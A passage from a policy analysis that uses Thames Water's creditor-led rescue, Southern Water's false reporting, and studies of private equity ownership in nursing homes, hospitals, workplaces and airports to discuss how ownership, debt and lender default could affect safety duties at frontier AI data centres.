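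In early 2025 the courts approved an emergency loan of up to £3 billion, which kept Thames Water going. The American investment firm KKR considered buying a stake but pulled out that June, as Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd June 2025* (2025) records. That left Thames negotiating mainly with London & Valley Water, a consortium of its senior lenders. Its members include the fund managers Elliott, Silver Point and Invesco, according to The News International's *Thames Water creditors pitch $4.58bn equity as final rescue bid* (2026).

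### Lenders with influence but no undertakings

Ofwat decided that Thames Water's lenders were not its ultimate controllers, though they seemed likely to qualify because the test is control or material influence, not owning shares. Campbell (2025), an Ofwat director, explained the decision in *Thames Water Utilities Limited*, a letter to the chair of the Commons business committee.

To identify ultimate controllers, Ofwat asks who has the power to influence the company, whether or not they use it, and looks mainly for formal rights such as a board seat or a veto. The shareholders still had such rights under an agreement among themselves, so they remained ultimate controllers even though they had stopped taking part. The lenders, more than 100 institutions holding over £13 billion of debt, had no such rights and dealt with Thames through an informal committee that could not make decisions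 for its members. Campbell added that a bidder does not control a company just by discussing its future, and that it would be very unusual to treat a bidder as a controller before it owned any shares.

This reasoning fits Ofwat's guidance, but it had a strange result. Investors who had written off their investment and left the board were still bound by undertakings, while the lenders whose cash kept Thames running had given none. Much of Ofwat's evidence also came from Thames and the lenders' lawyers, who had little reason to want a different conclusion.

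In September 2026 the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (EFRA) Committee called for the safeguards on water companies' ultimate controllers to apply to creditors once they become economic owners in practice, or are likely to. Its summary, *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation* (EFRA Committee, 2026), notes that the current rules require checks on the suitability of a water company's shareholders but not its creditors. A Thames representative had told the committee that the lenders were "essentially the economic owners". The committee also wants either the regulator or the company to investigate every prospective owner.

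Ofwat's position has become harder to defend since Campbell's letter. In October 2026 the consortium chose Lord Hutton as the next chair of Thames, although it did not yet own the company (London & Valley Water, *Thames Water Chair Designate announced*, 2026). In November Thames signed an agreement with senior lenders that requires it to make reasonable efforts to agree a rescue that most of its main class of lenders support. Thames does not have to accept the consortium's terms (Wraight, *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors holding over £12bn*, 2026), but its promise to seek its lenders' approval for its future structure gives them some influence over it.

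A good argument against treating lenders as owners is that banks would charge more or refuse to lend if lending to a struggling company brought an owner's duties, just when the company most needed cash. The committee's proposal partly avoids this by applying only once creditors have taken the owners' place. A regulator could narrow the proposal further by requiring undertakings only from lenders who are bidding for the company or whose consent the company needs for its business plan.

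### Relief from penalties as the price of new money

The consortium offered to write off some of the debt it held and put in new money in return for easier terms from Ofwat. It improved its offer over fourteen months of negotiation. The table is based on reports by MyFinanceReporter, Wraight and Reuters, and on a government statement to Parliament.

| Offer | Senior debt written off | New equity | Penalties and standards |
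|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 25% | £3.15 billion | Would pay outstanding penalties; wanted more lenient targets |
| March 2026 | 30% | £3.35 billion | Wanted lower performance standards and more time for major investments |
| December 2026 | About 40% (£6.4 billion) | £3.5 billion | Would pay outstanding fines without charging customers; still wanted changes to Ofwat's settlement for 2025–30 |

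The government objected to the March offer. In June Emma Reynolds (2026), then environment secretary, told Parliament that the offer would place an unfair cost on customers, reduce performance standards and delay work on drinking water safety and sewage treatment. The EFRA Committee's chair, Alistair Carmichael, compared the consortium's proposals to handing the car keys back to joyriders, and in September the committee urged ministers to reject the proposals.

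The Independent Water Commission, which the government set up under Sir Jon Cunliffe, suggested that a regulator might need to relieve a failing company of some fines during a turnaround. Otherwise, a new owner would be paying for failures that it did not cause and could not put right in its first year. Fines also take money that the company could spend on repairs, so the failures continue and bring more fines. The EFRA Committee accepts that this "doom loop" exists, and expects Thames to incur more than £900 million in penalties over five years. It still opposes relief, because the public would see that as a reward for failure.

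Penalties appear to be a smaller part of Thames's problem than interest. The expected penalties of £900 million over five years average £180 million a year. Thames paid £338 million in interest in the six months to September 2025, according to the MP in the Westminster Brief debate, or about £676 million a year at that rate. Forgiving every expected penalty would help Thames about as much as cutting its interest bill by a quarter. The consortium's members receive much of that interest, so they could provide the same relief themselves. The larger write-off in their latest offer would provide some of it.

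A regulator can also give a new owner time without waiving the penalties altogether. It could suspend a fine while the company keeps to a dated repair plan, and collect it in full if the company falls behind. That would answer most of the Commission's concern and still give the owner a reason to do the work. A general waiver would lead later buyers to expect one too, and they might hold back their money until they got it.

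Under the December offer, Thames would apparently go on paying for poor performance. The offer includes a reserve of £1.47 billion for possible performance fines, according to EconoTimes' *Lenders Propose £10 Billion Package to Avert Thames Water Nationalization* (2026). But it is based on spending £21.1 billion over the five years, against the £20.5 billion Ofwat allowed, and depends on adjustments to Ofwat's settlement. Wraight (2026), in *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat*, reports that customers' bills would stay close to the level Ofwat set.

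### Special administration

Special administration gave ministers an alternative to accepting the lenders' terms. The High Court appoints an administrator, who keeps the water service running while the company is restructured or sold. Owners and lenders can lose heavily, so the threat of special administration should persuade them to fix a failing company early.

Under the Water Industry Act 1991, the court can make the order if the company cannot pay its debts, or if it has breached an enforcement order or one of its main duties so seriously that it would be "inappropriate" for the company to keep its licence. The act does not say how serious the breach must be. The EFRA Committee concluded that an application based on performance alone would risk a legal battle, leaving insolvency as the only credible route. In January 2026 a minister told MPs that the government would not hesitate to apply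 if Thames became insolvent, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 6th January 2026* (2026).

Relying on insolvency to trigger special administration lets the lenders, who would lose the most from it, prevent it by lending more. In September the committee expected Thames to run out of money at the end of 2026. By early December Thames had a larger emergency loan facility, and the lenders had agreed to ask the court to postpone repayment of all its senior debt due in 2027 until March 2028. Thames can therefore continue to breach its licence for as long as its lenders consider it worthwhile to keep funding the company.

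The campaign group Good Law Project (2026) argues that ministers and officials have misread the law. In a letter to Ofwat that September, it pointed out that Thames had breached its licence by losing its investment-grade ratings, and escaped enforcement only because Ofwat had accepted the company's promises in 2024. Ofwat could end that arrangement and issue an enforcement order. Thames could not comply, so Ofwat or the government could then go to court. The group adds that Thames is solvent only because Ofwat tolerates the breach.

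Officials had also told the Guardian that an administrator must get as much money as possible for creditors, which would make it expensive for the government to take over the company. Good Law Project replied that the administrator's first purpose is to see that somebody carries out the company's water and sewerage duties properly. Getting the best price is secondary, so the administrator could reject the highest bidder if it was unfit to run the company.

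The group has a reasonable case on the wording of the act. But its approach requires Ofwat to abandon an arrangement it chose, and then to win in court against lenders with billions of pounds at stake. Officials who expected to lose would be unlikely to try. The committee therefore recommends clear thresholds for special administration, and an earlier trigger if the owners of a failing company ignore an order to put in new money. The thresholds would have to be measurable to avoid the same argument about what counts as serious.

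The lenders' agreement of November 2026 may also make intervention more expensive. Thames has hedging contracts with banks to protect it against changes in interest rates and inflation. The agreement would give those banks an extra right to end the contracts if the state nationalised the company before a full rescue, and ending such contracts can require large payments. A licence could forbid a company to sign terms that penalise it when the government uses its legal powers.

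### The golden share offered in December

On 1 December 2026 Thames Water's board recommended the consortium's latest offer to Ofwat. The offer includes a golden share for the government, a special share that carries powers out of proportion to its value. According to Reuters' *Thames Water's creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026), the consortium says the share would give ministers a presence at shareholder meetings and let them enforce the new owners' binding undertakings.

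The right to enforce the owners' undertakings is the more valuable part of the golden share, because Ofwat is not a party to the existing undertakings and cannot sue the owners. Ofwat admitted at the time that an undertaking "is only as good as the Appointee's willingness to enforce it" (the appointee is the licensed water company). The golden share would let the government enforce the undertakings even if the owners controlled the company's board.

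The consortium calls this the first golden share of its kind in the water sector. The UK government held golden shares in the water companies for the first five years after privatisation in 1989, but used them to deter takeovers. A closer parallel is the golden share the US government obtained in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. It gives the president a veto over moving the headquarters, closing plants and cutting promised investment. A few months later, the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration reportedly threatened to use the veto. Golden shares can therefore change what an owner does after a sale, but the Illinois case also suggests that politicians will be tempted to use them to protect local jobs, whatever their original purpose.

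The operating company should issue any golden share. If a holding company issues it and lenders later seize the operating company, the government is left with a veto over a company that no longer owns anything important. The undertakings also have to bind whoever buys the shares next. At Thames, the new owners would take no dividends until the company left the turnaround regime, which they expect no earlier than April 2035, but the ban would end sooner if Thames returned to the stock market. They could then sell their shares at a profit, and the government would be relying on promises made by former owners.

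EconoTimes reported on 3 December that Ofwat was still reviewing the offer. If Ofwat accepts it, a public consultation and court approval must follow. The separate plan to postpone the 2027 debts is due before the court on 13 January 2027.

### How much of this was the owners' fault

Macquarie rejects the claim that it ruined Thames. It says that the company invested more than £11 billion under Macquarie's ownership, a record at the time, and had an investment-grade rating when Macquarie sold. Both points are fair, and the debt has grown by another £9 billion since the sale, partly because much of it rises with inflation. But by 2017 debt was already about four-fifths of the asset value on which Ofwat lets the company earn a return, compared with the three-fifths or so that Ofwat assumed in its calculations. That left the next owners little room for a rise in interest rates or a few bad years.

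Some investors blame the prices set by Ofwat, which allowed Thames £4 billion less for 2025–30 than the company had requested, though it also judged the company's plan inadequate. Others blame the network's age, since much of it is Victorian. In the EFRA Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the chief executive, Chris Weston, told MPs that the sewers were not designed for the amount of rain they now receive. EconoTimes' *Thames Water Pre-Tax Profit Falls to £156 Million as Debt Climbs* (2026) reported that Thames also had more leaks and supply failures in the summer of 2026, the hottest on record in Britain.

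Old pipes and low prices help to explain why Thames needs so much money, but not why it paid dividends while its debts tripled. Other English water companies have old sewers and the same regulator, and several have kept sound ratings. Ofwat's chief executive wrote to campaigners in February 2026 that the owners and managers are fundamentally responsible for putting Thames right, while Ofwat is responsible for having suitable rules (Walters, 2026). Those rules let the debt build up, so Ofwat deserves a fair share of the blame.

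The lenders argue that repairing the company quickly matters more than its past. They said in June that their plan was "by far the fastest route" to better service and would cost taxpayers nothing, according to Terra Daily's *UK govt opposes private rescue bid for Thames Water*. Special administration would require public money at first, though the EFRA Committee thinks a later sale could recover some of it. Speed is an advantage when pipes are leaking, but the lenders have spent more than a year negotiating the terms, and the company's debt rose by £1.3 billion in the six months to September.

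### The same problems at a data centre

Timing would matter just as much for a frontier compute facility. If a fund loads the operator with debt when it buys the facility, a regulator that starts work a year later can improve the reporting rules but cannot easily remove the debt, so a cap on the operator's borrowing has to be in place before the sale closes.

Creditors could also gain influence over a data centre without becoming owners. Suppose the loan to the hypothetical facility's operator falls due, and the lenders agree to extend it only if the operator fills its empty halls quickly. The operator might then accept a customer it would otherwise refuse. No shares or chips would have changed hands, so the lenders would need nobody's consent. A licence could deal with this by treating a lender as a controller if the operator needs that lender's approval for its budget or its choice of customers.

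Buyers of data centres would have a weaker case than Thames for relief from penalties. Thames needs more than £12.7 billion of investment in five years, whereas the three safety duties at the hypothetical facility cost $3 million a year, which a new owner can afford from the first day. Relief might still make sense for breaches that happened before the sale. If a buyer finds that the seller kept no access logs, the regulator could waive the fine in return for a prompt report and a date for fixing the problem. It would have no reason to suspend the duty to cooperate with shutdowns in the meantime.

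Other parts of the Thames case depend on water being a monopoly. Thames's revenue in the six months to September 2026 was about £1.96 billion, almost unchanged from the year before, according to Business Quarter's *Thames Water debt rises as profits fall* (2026). This steady income gives lenders a reason to keep a failing company running for years. If a data centre lost its only tenant, its lenders might prefer to take the chips rather than keep it running.

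The government also cannot close Thames, because 16 million people need its water, and everyone bidding for the company knows this. A regulator could order most AI data centres to stop serving customers until they complied, and the result would be some delayed work and lost rent. The threat of such an order is therefore more believable than the threat of special administration has been at Thames. It would be weaker at a data centre that ran essential public services, so the regulator should find out in advance which customers could not move elsewhere.

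## Studies of fund ownership and safety

Thames Water is a single case, and old pipes or weak rules might explain its troubles just as well as its ownership. To see whether fund ownership affects safety more generally, economists and doctors have studied nursing homes, hospitals, workplaces and airports before and after funds bought them. Most of the buyers were private equity funds, which buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and typically sell them within three to seven years. Infrastructure funds are part of the same business but tend to hold their assets longer.

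The results conflict. After funds took over, more patients died in American nursing homes, but fewer workers were injured in American factories, warehouses and shops.

### Nursing homes and hospitals

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) gives the most alarming estimate. It compares 1,674 for-profit nursing homes that private equity firms bought in 128 deals between 2004 and 2015 with other for-profit homes. Its data cover 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. About one in six of these patients died in the home or within 90 days of leaving.

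In a simple comparison, the death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points more at the purchased homes than elsewhere, a relative increase of about 2%. But the purchased homes also began to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues accounted for this by using how close each patient lived to a fund-owned home. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, and living near a fund-owned one should have nothing to do with how ill they are. With this method, the researchers estimate that going to a fund-owned home raised the risk of death by 11%, or about 18 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients.

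The 2% and 11% figures are far apart, and the larger one is right only if distance is unrelated to health risks that the researchers could not measure. Distance was unrelated to the risks they could measure, and deaths did not start rising before the purchases. Still, the funds chose which homes to buy, so the result may not hold for homes they passed over. Huang and Bowblis (2019) used a similar method to study five chains in Ohio and found little sign of worse care, but they did not look at deaths.

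Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a purchase. Interest payments more than tripled, and rents rose because new owners often sold the buildings and leased them back. In one of the largest deals, the investment firm Carlyle bought the chain HCR ManorCare for about $6.3 billion in 2007, three-quarters of it borrowed, and sold the chain's property for $6.1 billion four years later. The chain could not keep up with its rent and interest, and entered bankruptcy in 2018. A data centre operator that sells its building and rents it back takes on similar fixed payments, so a cap on its borrowing should count long leases as debt.

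Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes*, compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms bought with 259 similar hospitals, using 4.8 million Medicare stays between 2009 and 2019. They counted hospital-acquired conditions, meaning preventable harms such as falls and infections that a patient did not have on arrival. In the three years after a purchase, these rose by 25.4% at the purchased hospitals relative to the others. Bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in a large vein) rose by 38%, although the hospitals placed 16% fewer lines. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, perhaps because the patients were younger and the hospitals transferred more of them elsewhere, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. Kannan and colleagues do not claim that the purchases caused the harm, because funds may pick hospitals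 for reasons the data do not show.

The 25% increase was only 4.6 extra cases per 10,000 stays. The average purchased hospital had about 13,000 of these stays over the whole study, so it would have seen roughly one extra case a year. Nobody looking at a single hospital could have distinguished that from chance. Frontier compute facilities are few and serious incidents at them should be rare, so a regulator that relied on incident statistics to identify careless owners might wait decades. The regulator would have to test the operators' controls directly.

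Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* describes a second study by Kannan, Song and others, published in September 2025. The study compared 49 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 293 others. Emergency department deaths rose by seven per 10,000 visits, or 13%, and spending on salaries there fell by 18%. The hospitals also spent less on salaries in intensive care, but deaths there did not change significantly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*. Staffing cuts therefore plausibly explain some of the rise in emergency deaths, but probably not all of it.

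### False reports at Southern Water

Southern Water treats sewage along much of England's south-east coast. A consortium of infrastructure and pension funds, including funds run by JP Morgan and UBS, bought it in 2007. Its record is the closest precedent for incident reporting, because the company was supposed to report its own failures to regulators.

Between 2010 and 2017, Southern gave false data about the performance of its sewage works. Ofwat (2019) concluded that the misreporting was deliberate and involved senior managers. The company had to sample its own treated water. Utility Week's *Breakdown* describes one trick, the "artificial no flow event", in which staff made sure there was no water to sample, so the works passed automatically.

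The deception came to light because Ofwat, the regulator, sent Southern a detailed request for information in June 2017. The company found the irregularities that November while collecting the material. Ofwat set a penalty of £37.7 million, then reduced it to £3 million because Southern agreed to compensate its customers with about £123 million over five years. Of that, £91.2 million represented penalties the company had avoided by reporting false results.

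On those figures, the deterrent was weak. Being caught cost Southern about £126 million, including the £3 million penalty. A company that could save £91.2 million by cheating would expect to profit unless it thought its chance of being caught was at least 72% (91.2 ÷ 125.9). Adding the £90 million criminal fine that Southern later received lowers the break-even chance to 42%, still higher than many companies would expect.

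The criminal case against Southern Water began in November 2014, when tests on shellfish at Whitstable in Kent found high levels of *E. coli*, a sign of sewage. Investigators from the Environment Agency, which enforces pollution law, checked a site diary and found that a nearby pumping station had released raw sewage for 20 hours without reporting it. The case grew to cover 6,971 illegal discharges from 17 sites between 2010 and 2015 (Johnson, 2021, *Environment Agency v Southern Water Services Limited Sentencing Remarks*). The Eastchurch works had consistently reported no spills, but it had released untreated sewage 257 times. When officers tried to seize documents, employees obstructed them and said that managers or the company's solicitor had told them to. Three were convicted of obstruction.

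It is hard to say how much of this was the funds' fault, because Southern is one company with no comparison group and some of the misconduct began before they owned it. At the Eastchurch works, a board across the inlet channel had limited how much sewage could be treated since at least 2005. In February 2008 Ofwat fined Southern £20.3 million for deliberately misreporting customer service data, mostly from before the funds bought the company. Southern went on giving its regulator false figures for most of the decade after they bought it. A data centre's buyer could guard against inheriting false reporting by comparing a sample of the seller's incident reports with the original logs before the sale closes.

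In July 2026 the same judge sentenced Southern for further offences committed between 2019 and 2021, some of which concerned late reporting. Southern's permits required it to report an emergency overflow within 24 hours. After a pumping station at Margate released sewage in July 2019, the company sent a first report within about eight hours but took 32 hours to send an effective one. By then two tides had passed, which made the damage difficult to assess. Johnson (2026), in *Environment Agency v Southern Water Sentencing Remarks*, adds that nobody was on duty at the site and there was no on-call roster. The staff who eventually came did not know the site well enough to fix the problem quickly.

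Southern assured a court in 2016 that the site would have staff around the clock, then withdrew them in 2018. It said new equipment had made the site more reliable, and denied that it was saving money. The judge found no documented decision or risk assessment to justify the change, and treated the failure as deliberate. A new owner of a data centre could miss a reporting deadline in the same way if it cut the night shift. The duty should specify what a report must contain and who must be available to write it.

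### Workplaces and airports

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) provides evidence in favour of funds. It covers buyouts of companies listed on US stock markets between 1997 and 2007, and compares each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry. Before the buyouts, there were about 6.7 injuries a year for every 100 employees. In the four years after them, the rate fell by 11% to 15% relative to the other workplaces. The decline began in the second year, about when changes in working methods should start to have an effect.

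Employers keep their own injury records, so the new owners might have reported fewer injuries without making work safer. Cohn and colleagues checked this against surprise visits by federal safety inspectors. After a buyout, inspectors were 9% to 12% less likely to find a violation and 22% to 29% less likely to find a serious one. Under-reporting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline. A data centre regulator could likewise compare operators' reports with the results of unannounced inspections.

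Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information and monitored operations more closely. Injuries also cost a company money fairly soon, through lost work, lawsuits and fines, so an owner who wants higher profits has a reason to prevent them.

The improvement may not extend to sales between funds. *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2018), an earlier draft, reports that injuries fell after buyouts of listed companies but not after buyouts of companies that were already private. Funds often sell data centres to other funds, and such a sale could bring new debt without improving safety.

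Airports are more like data centres, because infrastructure funds buy both. *All Clear for Takeoff* (Howell, Jang and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,444 airports, of which 437 had been privatised and 102 had belonged to an infrastructure fund at some point. Because funds might pick promising airports, the paper also looks closely at 30 privatisation deals in which a fund and another private bidder were both finalists. Where the fund won, passengers per flight rose by about 13%, the share of cancelled flights fell by almost half and operating income rose by 66%. There was little improvement where the other bidder won. The funds also enlarged terminals, so the rise in operating income did not come only from cutting costs.

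Thirty deals is a small sample, and the study's measures are of service, so an airport that cancels few flights could still be neglecting its fire crews. According to UC Riverside (2025), the researchers warn against generalising from airports, which face intense scrutiny. Howell and colleagues also cite Andonov and Rauh (2022), who found that private equity owners of American power plants charged higher prices. That finding is evidence about market power and has little bearing on safety.

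### Why the results differ

Howell and colleagues think customers explain much of the difference. Airlines know how well an airport performs and can bargain over it. Nursing home patients are often frail, tend to go to the nearest home and find it hard to judge the care in advance. Publishing information may not be enough to change this, since earlier research found that patients hardly respond to the US government's star ratings for nursing homes.

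How a facility is paid also matters. Government programmes pay nursing homes a set amount per day regardless of the quality of care, and quality fell mainly in homes that received an above-average share of their income from Medicare. The hospitals are harder to explain, because hospital-acquired conditions increased even though Medicare cuts payments to hospitals that perform badly on them. The most likely reason is that the hospitals saved more by employing fewer people than they lost in payments, though Kannan and colleagues did not test this. To deter neglect, a penalty has to cost the owner more than the neglect saves, and much more if the neglect may go undetected for years, as Southern Water's false reports did.

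The evidence on debt is the most persuasive, because more debt was associated with worse outcomes in two studies with opposite overall results. The decline in nursing home care was concentrated in homes with more debt and other liabilities. Workplace injuries fell less after buyouts that used more debt, although Cohn and colleagues had debt figures for only some of the deals. Neither result proves that debt was the cause, since funds may borrow more against certain kinds of company.

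There is less evidence that planning an early sale does harm. Cohn and colleagues even suggest that some funds are more patient than stock market investors, because injuries fell most at companies that had been under pressure to show quick profits. But a short holding period can let an owner escape the consequences of a breach. Southern's illegal discharges began in 2010 or earlier, and it was fined £90 million in 2021. A fund that bought the company in 2010 and sold it five years later would have left six years before the fine. The company would still have had to pay, so its next owners would have borne the cost unless they had discovered the problem and paid less for the shares.

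### Where the three duties fall

None of these studies covers data centres, so the last three rows of the table are inferences. These inferences assume that no regulator is inspecting the operator.

| Activity | Who can see poor performance | What good performance does to revenue | Result under fund ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport service | Airlines and passengers | Raises it | Improved |
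| Workplace safety | Workers and inspectors | Little directly, but it avoids fines and lost work | Improved at formerly listed companies |
| Nursing home care | Patients and families, with difficulty | Little | Worsened |
| Southern Water's reporting | Mainly its own staff | Lowers it, because honest reports bring penalties | False reports continued |
| Customer verification | Mainly the operator's staff | Lowers it when the operator refuses a customer | Likely to worsen |
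| Incident reporting | The operator's staff, sometimes the tenant | May lower it | Likely to worsen |
| Shutdown cooperation | Nobody, without a test | Little | Uncertain |

Customer verification seems the duty most at risk. Customers with something to hide prefer a careless operator, and honest customers cannot tell whether an operator checks anyone else. The US rule on remote access to chips gives overseas operators one commercial reason to be careful, since those that break it may be unable to buy more chips, but it gives an operator in Texas no such reason.

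The likely effect on incident reporting is more mixed. An AI developer wants to know at once if its model is stolen, and it can question an operator as expertly as an airline questions an airport. Fund owners might therefore spend more on detecting break-ins. But the developer and the operator may both prefer not to tell the government about them. Outsiders would have little chance of finding out, because a stolen model or a dangerous training run may leave no trace outside the building, unlike Southern's sewage, which contaminated oysters that other people tested.

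Customers already pay for some of what shutdown cooperation requires. Tenants want engineers on site day and night to keep the machines running, and a cloud provider must be able to cut off a customer who does not pay. A fund would probably keep those abilities. It has less reason to maintain the rest, such as a named person with authority to act on a government order and a way to isolate one customer without affecting others. A regulator could check for these with an unannounced drill.

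Tenants mainly notice whether the machines keep running. Funds have reduced flight cancellations at airports, and a fund could similarly make a data centre more reliable while neglecting all three safety duties. A regulator should therefore not accept a good reliability record as evidence of safety.

Owners differ in how much debt they take on and when they plan to sell. At the hypothetical facility, when the operator owed all $1.5 billion, its yearly interest was 40 times its compliance budget. A pension investor with little debt and no plan to sell would have much less reason to cut that budget. Gupta and colleagues conclude that restricting private equity purchases of nursing homes would save lives in the short term, but warn that it might also discourage companies from opening new ones. For data centres, a regulator could avoid that trade-off by letting funds buy them and inspecting most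 often where debt is high or a sale is near.

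## Default, insolvency and lenders who take over

An owner with heavy debts may lose a data centre before selling it. If the owner stops paying, its lenders can take the building, the chips or the operating company, and a bankruptcy court can approve the sale of each to a different buyer. When an English water company becomes insolvent, special administration can keep the service running, but AI data centres have nothing similar. Ordinary debt and bankruptcy law therefore determines who gets the equipment, and whether anyone still has to check customers, report incidents and obey shutdown orders.

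### Lending against chips

The best public record of chip-backed lending comes from CoreWeave, an American cloud company that rents out AI chips and must publish its main loan agreements. It had seven such loans at the end of September 2026, and the balances listed in Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (2026) total about $17.6 billion. The largest is an $8.5 billion loan from March, secured on chips and a contract to rent them to Meta, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* reports that in December the company set terms for another $4.3 billion to buy chips for Meta.

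CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), signed in May for up to $3.1 billion, is a typical example. CoreWeave set up a subsidiary to borrow the money and buy the chips, and the lenders advance about 71% of the equipment's cost. The subsidiary also holds the contracts with the customers who rent the chips, and uses their payments to repay the loan. It gets its services from CoreWeave under a management agreement, so it owns the chips but depends on CoreWeave's staff.

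The lenders have a claim on the subsidiary's shares and on nearly everything it owns, including the chips, the customer contracts and any data centre leases. Within 60 days of each advance, the subsidiary must give them the serial numbers of the racks it has bought. Lenders therefore already have a private version of the chip registry that governments lack. The subsidiary must also try to get the data centres' owners to sign access agreements, which normally let lenders in to reach their collateral. In some cases it must also seek step-in letters, which let lenders take the borrower's place in a lease.

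Some clauses in the loan agreement resemble the ring-fence that kept Oncor out of its parent's bankruptcy. The subsidiary must keep separate accounts, deal with its affiliates at arm's length and have an independent manager or director whom the lenders approve. CoreWeave would also cause a default if it sold the subsidiary without the lenders' consent, which gives them a power over sales that no AI regulator has. These terms protect the lenders' money but do little for safety. The subsidiary must obey the law, but breaking it violates the agreement only if doing so could cause the business serious financial harm. Careless customer checks might go on for years without posing that much financial risk.

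The agreement is much stricter about money laundering, corruption and sanctions, where failing to maintain compliance policies is a default with no time allowed to fix it. Lenders could treat customer verification the same way if a law gave them a reason to.

Another clause makes it a default if a customer contract is suspended "for any reason", unless the borrower replaces the contract within 90 days. Obeying a government order to stop serving one large customer could therefore put the whole loan at risk, and the operator's managers would know this when the order arrived. A law on shutdown cooperation should say that obeying a lawful order cannot count as a default. Lenders would probably object, since they look closely at any term that could end a customer contract when the law changes, according to *GPUaaS*, the law firm A&O Shearman's guide to renting out AI chips.

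In some deals the financier owns the chips from the start and leases them out. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a lease of up to $51.3 billion between SpaceX and a company managed by the investment firm Apollo. SpaceX pays 15% of the cost upfront and the rest over four and three-quarter years. If SpaceX defaulted, the owner would not need to foreclose, because it would be recovering its own property.

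### Signs of strain

CoreWeave's revenue rose 168% year on year to $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) quotes one analyst who called the company "a structurally challenged business". CoreWeave must repay nearly $11 billion of principal in 2027. It has said it will not issue more unsecured debt at current interest rates, and will rely instead on chip-backed loans, customers' advance payments, credit from suppliers and its own cash flow.

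Much of the risk comes from mismatched contract lengths. Jeffrey Moerdler, a data centre lawyer, told Bisnow that specialist AI cloud companies were signing 15-year leases on buildings while their customers committed for three years at most. Lenders have begun to accept a similar mismatch. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), CoreWeave's loan of August 2026 runs for about five years and, unlike its earlier loans, does not depend on customer contracts that last as long as the debt. When customer contracts end before the debt is repaid, the borrower will need new customers quickly to keep up its payments, and it may be tempted to check them less carefully.

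No large AI cloud company appears to have gone bankrupt in 2025 or 2026. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* that Microsoft cancelled a UK data centre project in October 2026, which put the British company Nscale's planned stock market listing in doubt. Nvidia may rescue some AI cloud companies because it would lose a great deal if they failed. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes the chipmaker as something of a central bank for them.

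The closest recent parallels are bankruptcies of Bitcoin miners. NFN8 Group filed for bankruptcy in Texas in February 2026 after a fire halved its capacity. It owed money to more than 250 companies and individuals that leased it equipment, according to Chapter11Cases' *Bitcoin Mining Company NFN8 Group Files Chapter 11*. A regulator dealing with such a bankruptcy would have to find out which lessor had a claim on each machine. Poolin Technology filed in July 2026 and already had a buyer for two Texas sites at $52 million, according to ElevenFlo's *Poolin Technology Files Chapter 11, Lines Up $52M Sale to Thor CALAP*. A buyer can acquire sites this way without taking on the old company.

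### Default at the hypothetical facility

In the bad year described earlier, the hypothetical facility's operator owes $1.5 billion and falls $18 million short of its interest and compliance costs. If its owners refuse to cover the shortfall, the lenders can enforce the building debt. They could take the operator's shares, which the fund has pledged to them. As in any share sale, the operator would keep its duties. American commercial law allows lenders to sell pledged shares without a court case, often within a couple of months.

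Lenders could instead foreclose on the building. In Texas, a lender can usually auction a commercial property after 21 days' notice, while in New York it must bring a lawsuit that can take more than a year. As in an asset sale, any duty on the operating company would stay with that company after it lost the site. A regulator should therefore prefer lenders to take the company's shares. Lenders often prefer that too, because it preserves the contracts that bring in the rent, but they might take only the building if the company has large unpaid fines.

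Suppose the AI developer then stops paying for the chips as well. The chip company bought them two years ago for $1.6 billion and borrowed 70% of that, or $1.12 billion, which it was repaying in equal monthly amounts over four and a half years. It still owes about $622 million. The lenders can recover all of this by removing and selling the chips if the sale brings in more than 39% of the original price (622 ÷ 1,600) after expenses. If it would bring in less, they would do better to leave the chips in the building and rent them out, provided somebody will pay enough rent.

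The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows lenders to repossess equipment without a court order if they do so peacefully, or to disable it in place. A lender could therefore shut down a training run to pressure a borrower, with no duty to tell a regulator or preserve the logs. If the lenders moved the chips, the operator would have nothing left to supervise, and the safety duties would depend on who ran the next site.

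There is a realistic possibility that lenders who leave the chips in place will rent them to a customer the operator has never checked. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, writes that lenders to the AI company xAI can take over its 200,000-chip Colossus cluster near Memphis if the company defaults. They could then rent the cluster to other AI companies until they had recovered their money.

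McNulty doubts that lenders would want to do this, because a cluster's value depends heavily on the people who run it. She estimates that about 9% of modern AI chips fail each year, which at the hypothetical facility would be about 4,500 chips a year, or 12 a day. Lenders would therefore have a strong reason to keep the repair engineers, but less reason to keep the people who check customers, since the machines would run just as well without those checks.

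The access agreement is a good place to add safety terms, because lenders need the building owner to sign it. The terms could require lenders to notify the regulator before moving or disabling chips, and bar them from connecting a new customer until the operator had completed its checks. The terms would have to be compulsory, because an owner who was also short of money might otherwise drop them in return for a small concession. They would also need a fallback, because CoreWeave's agreement requires only reasonable or best efforts to obtain access agreements, so some loans may have none.

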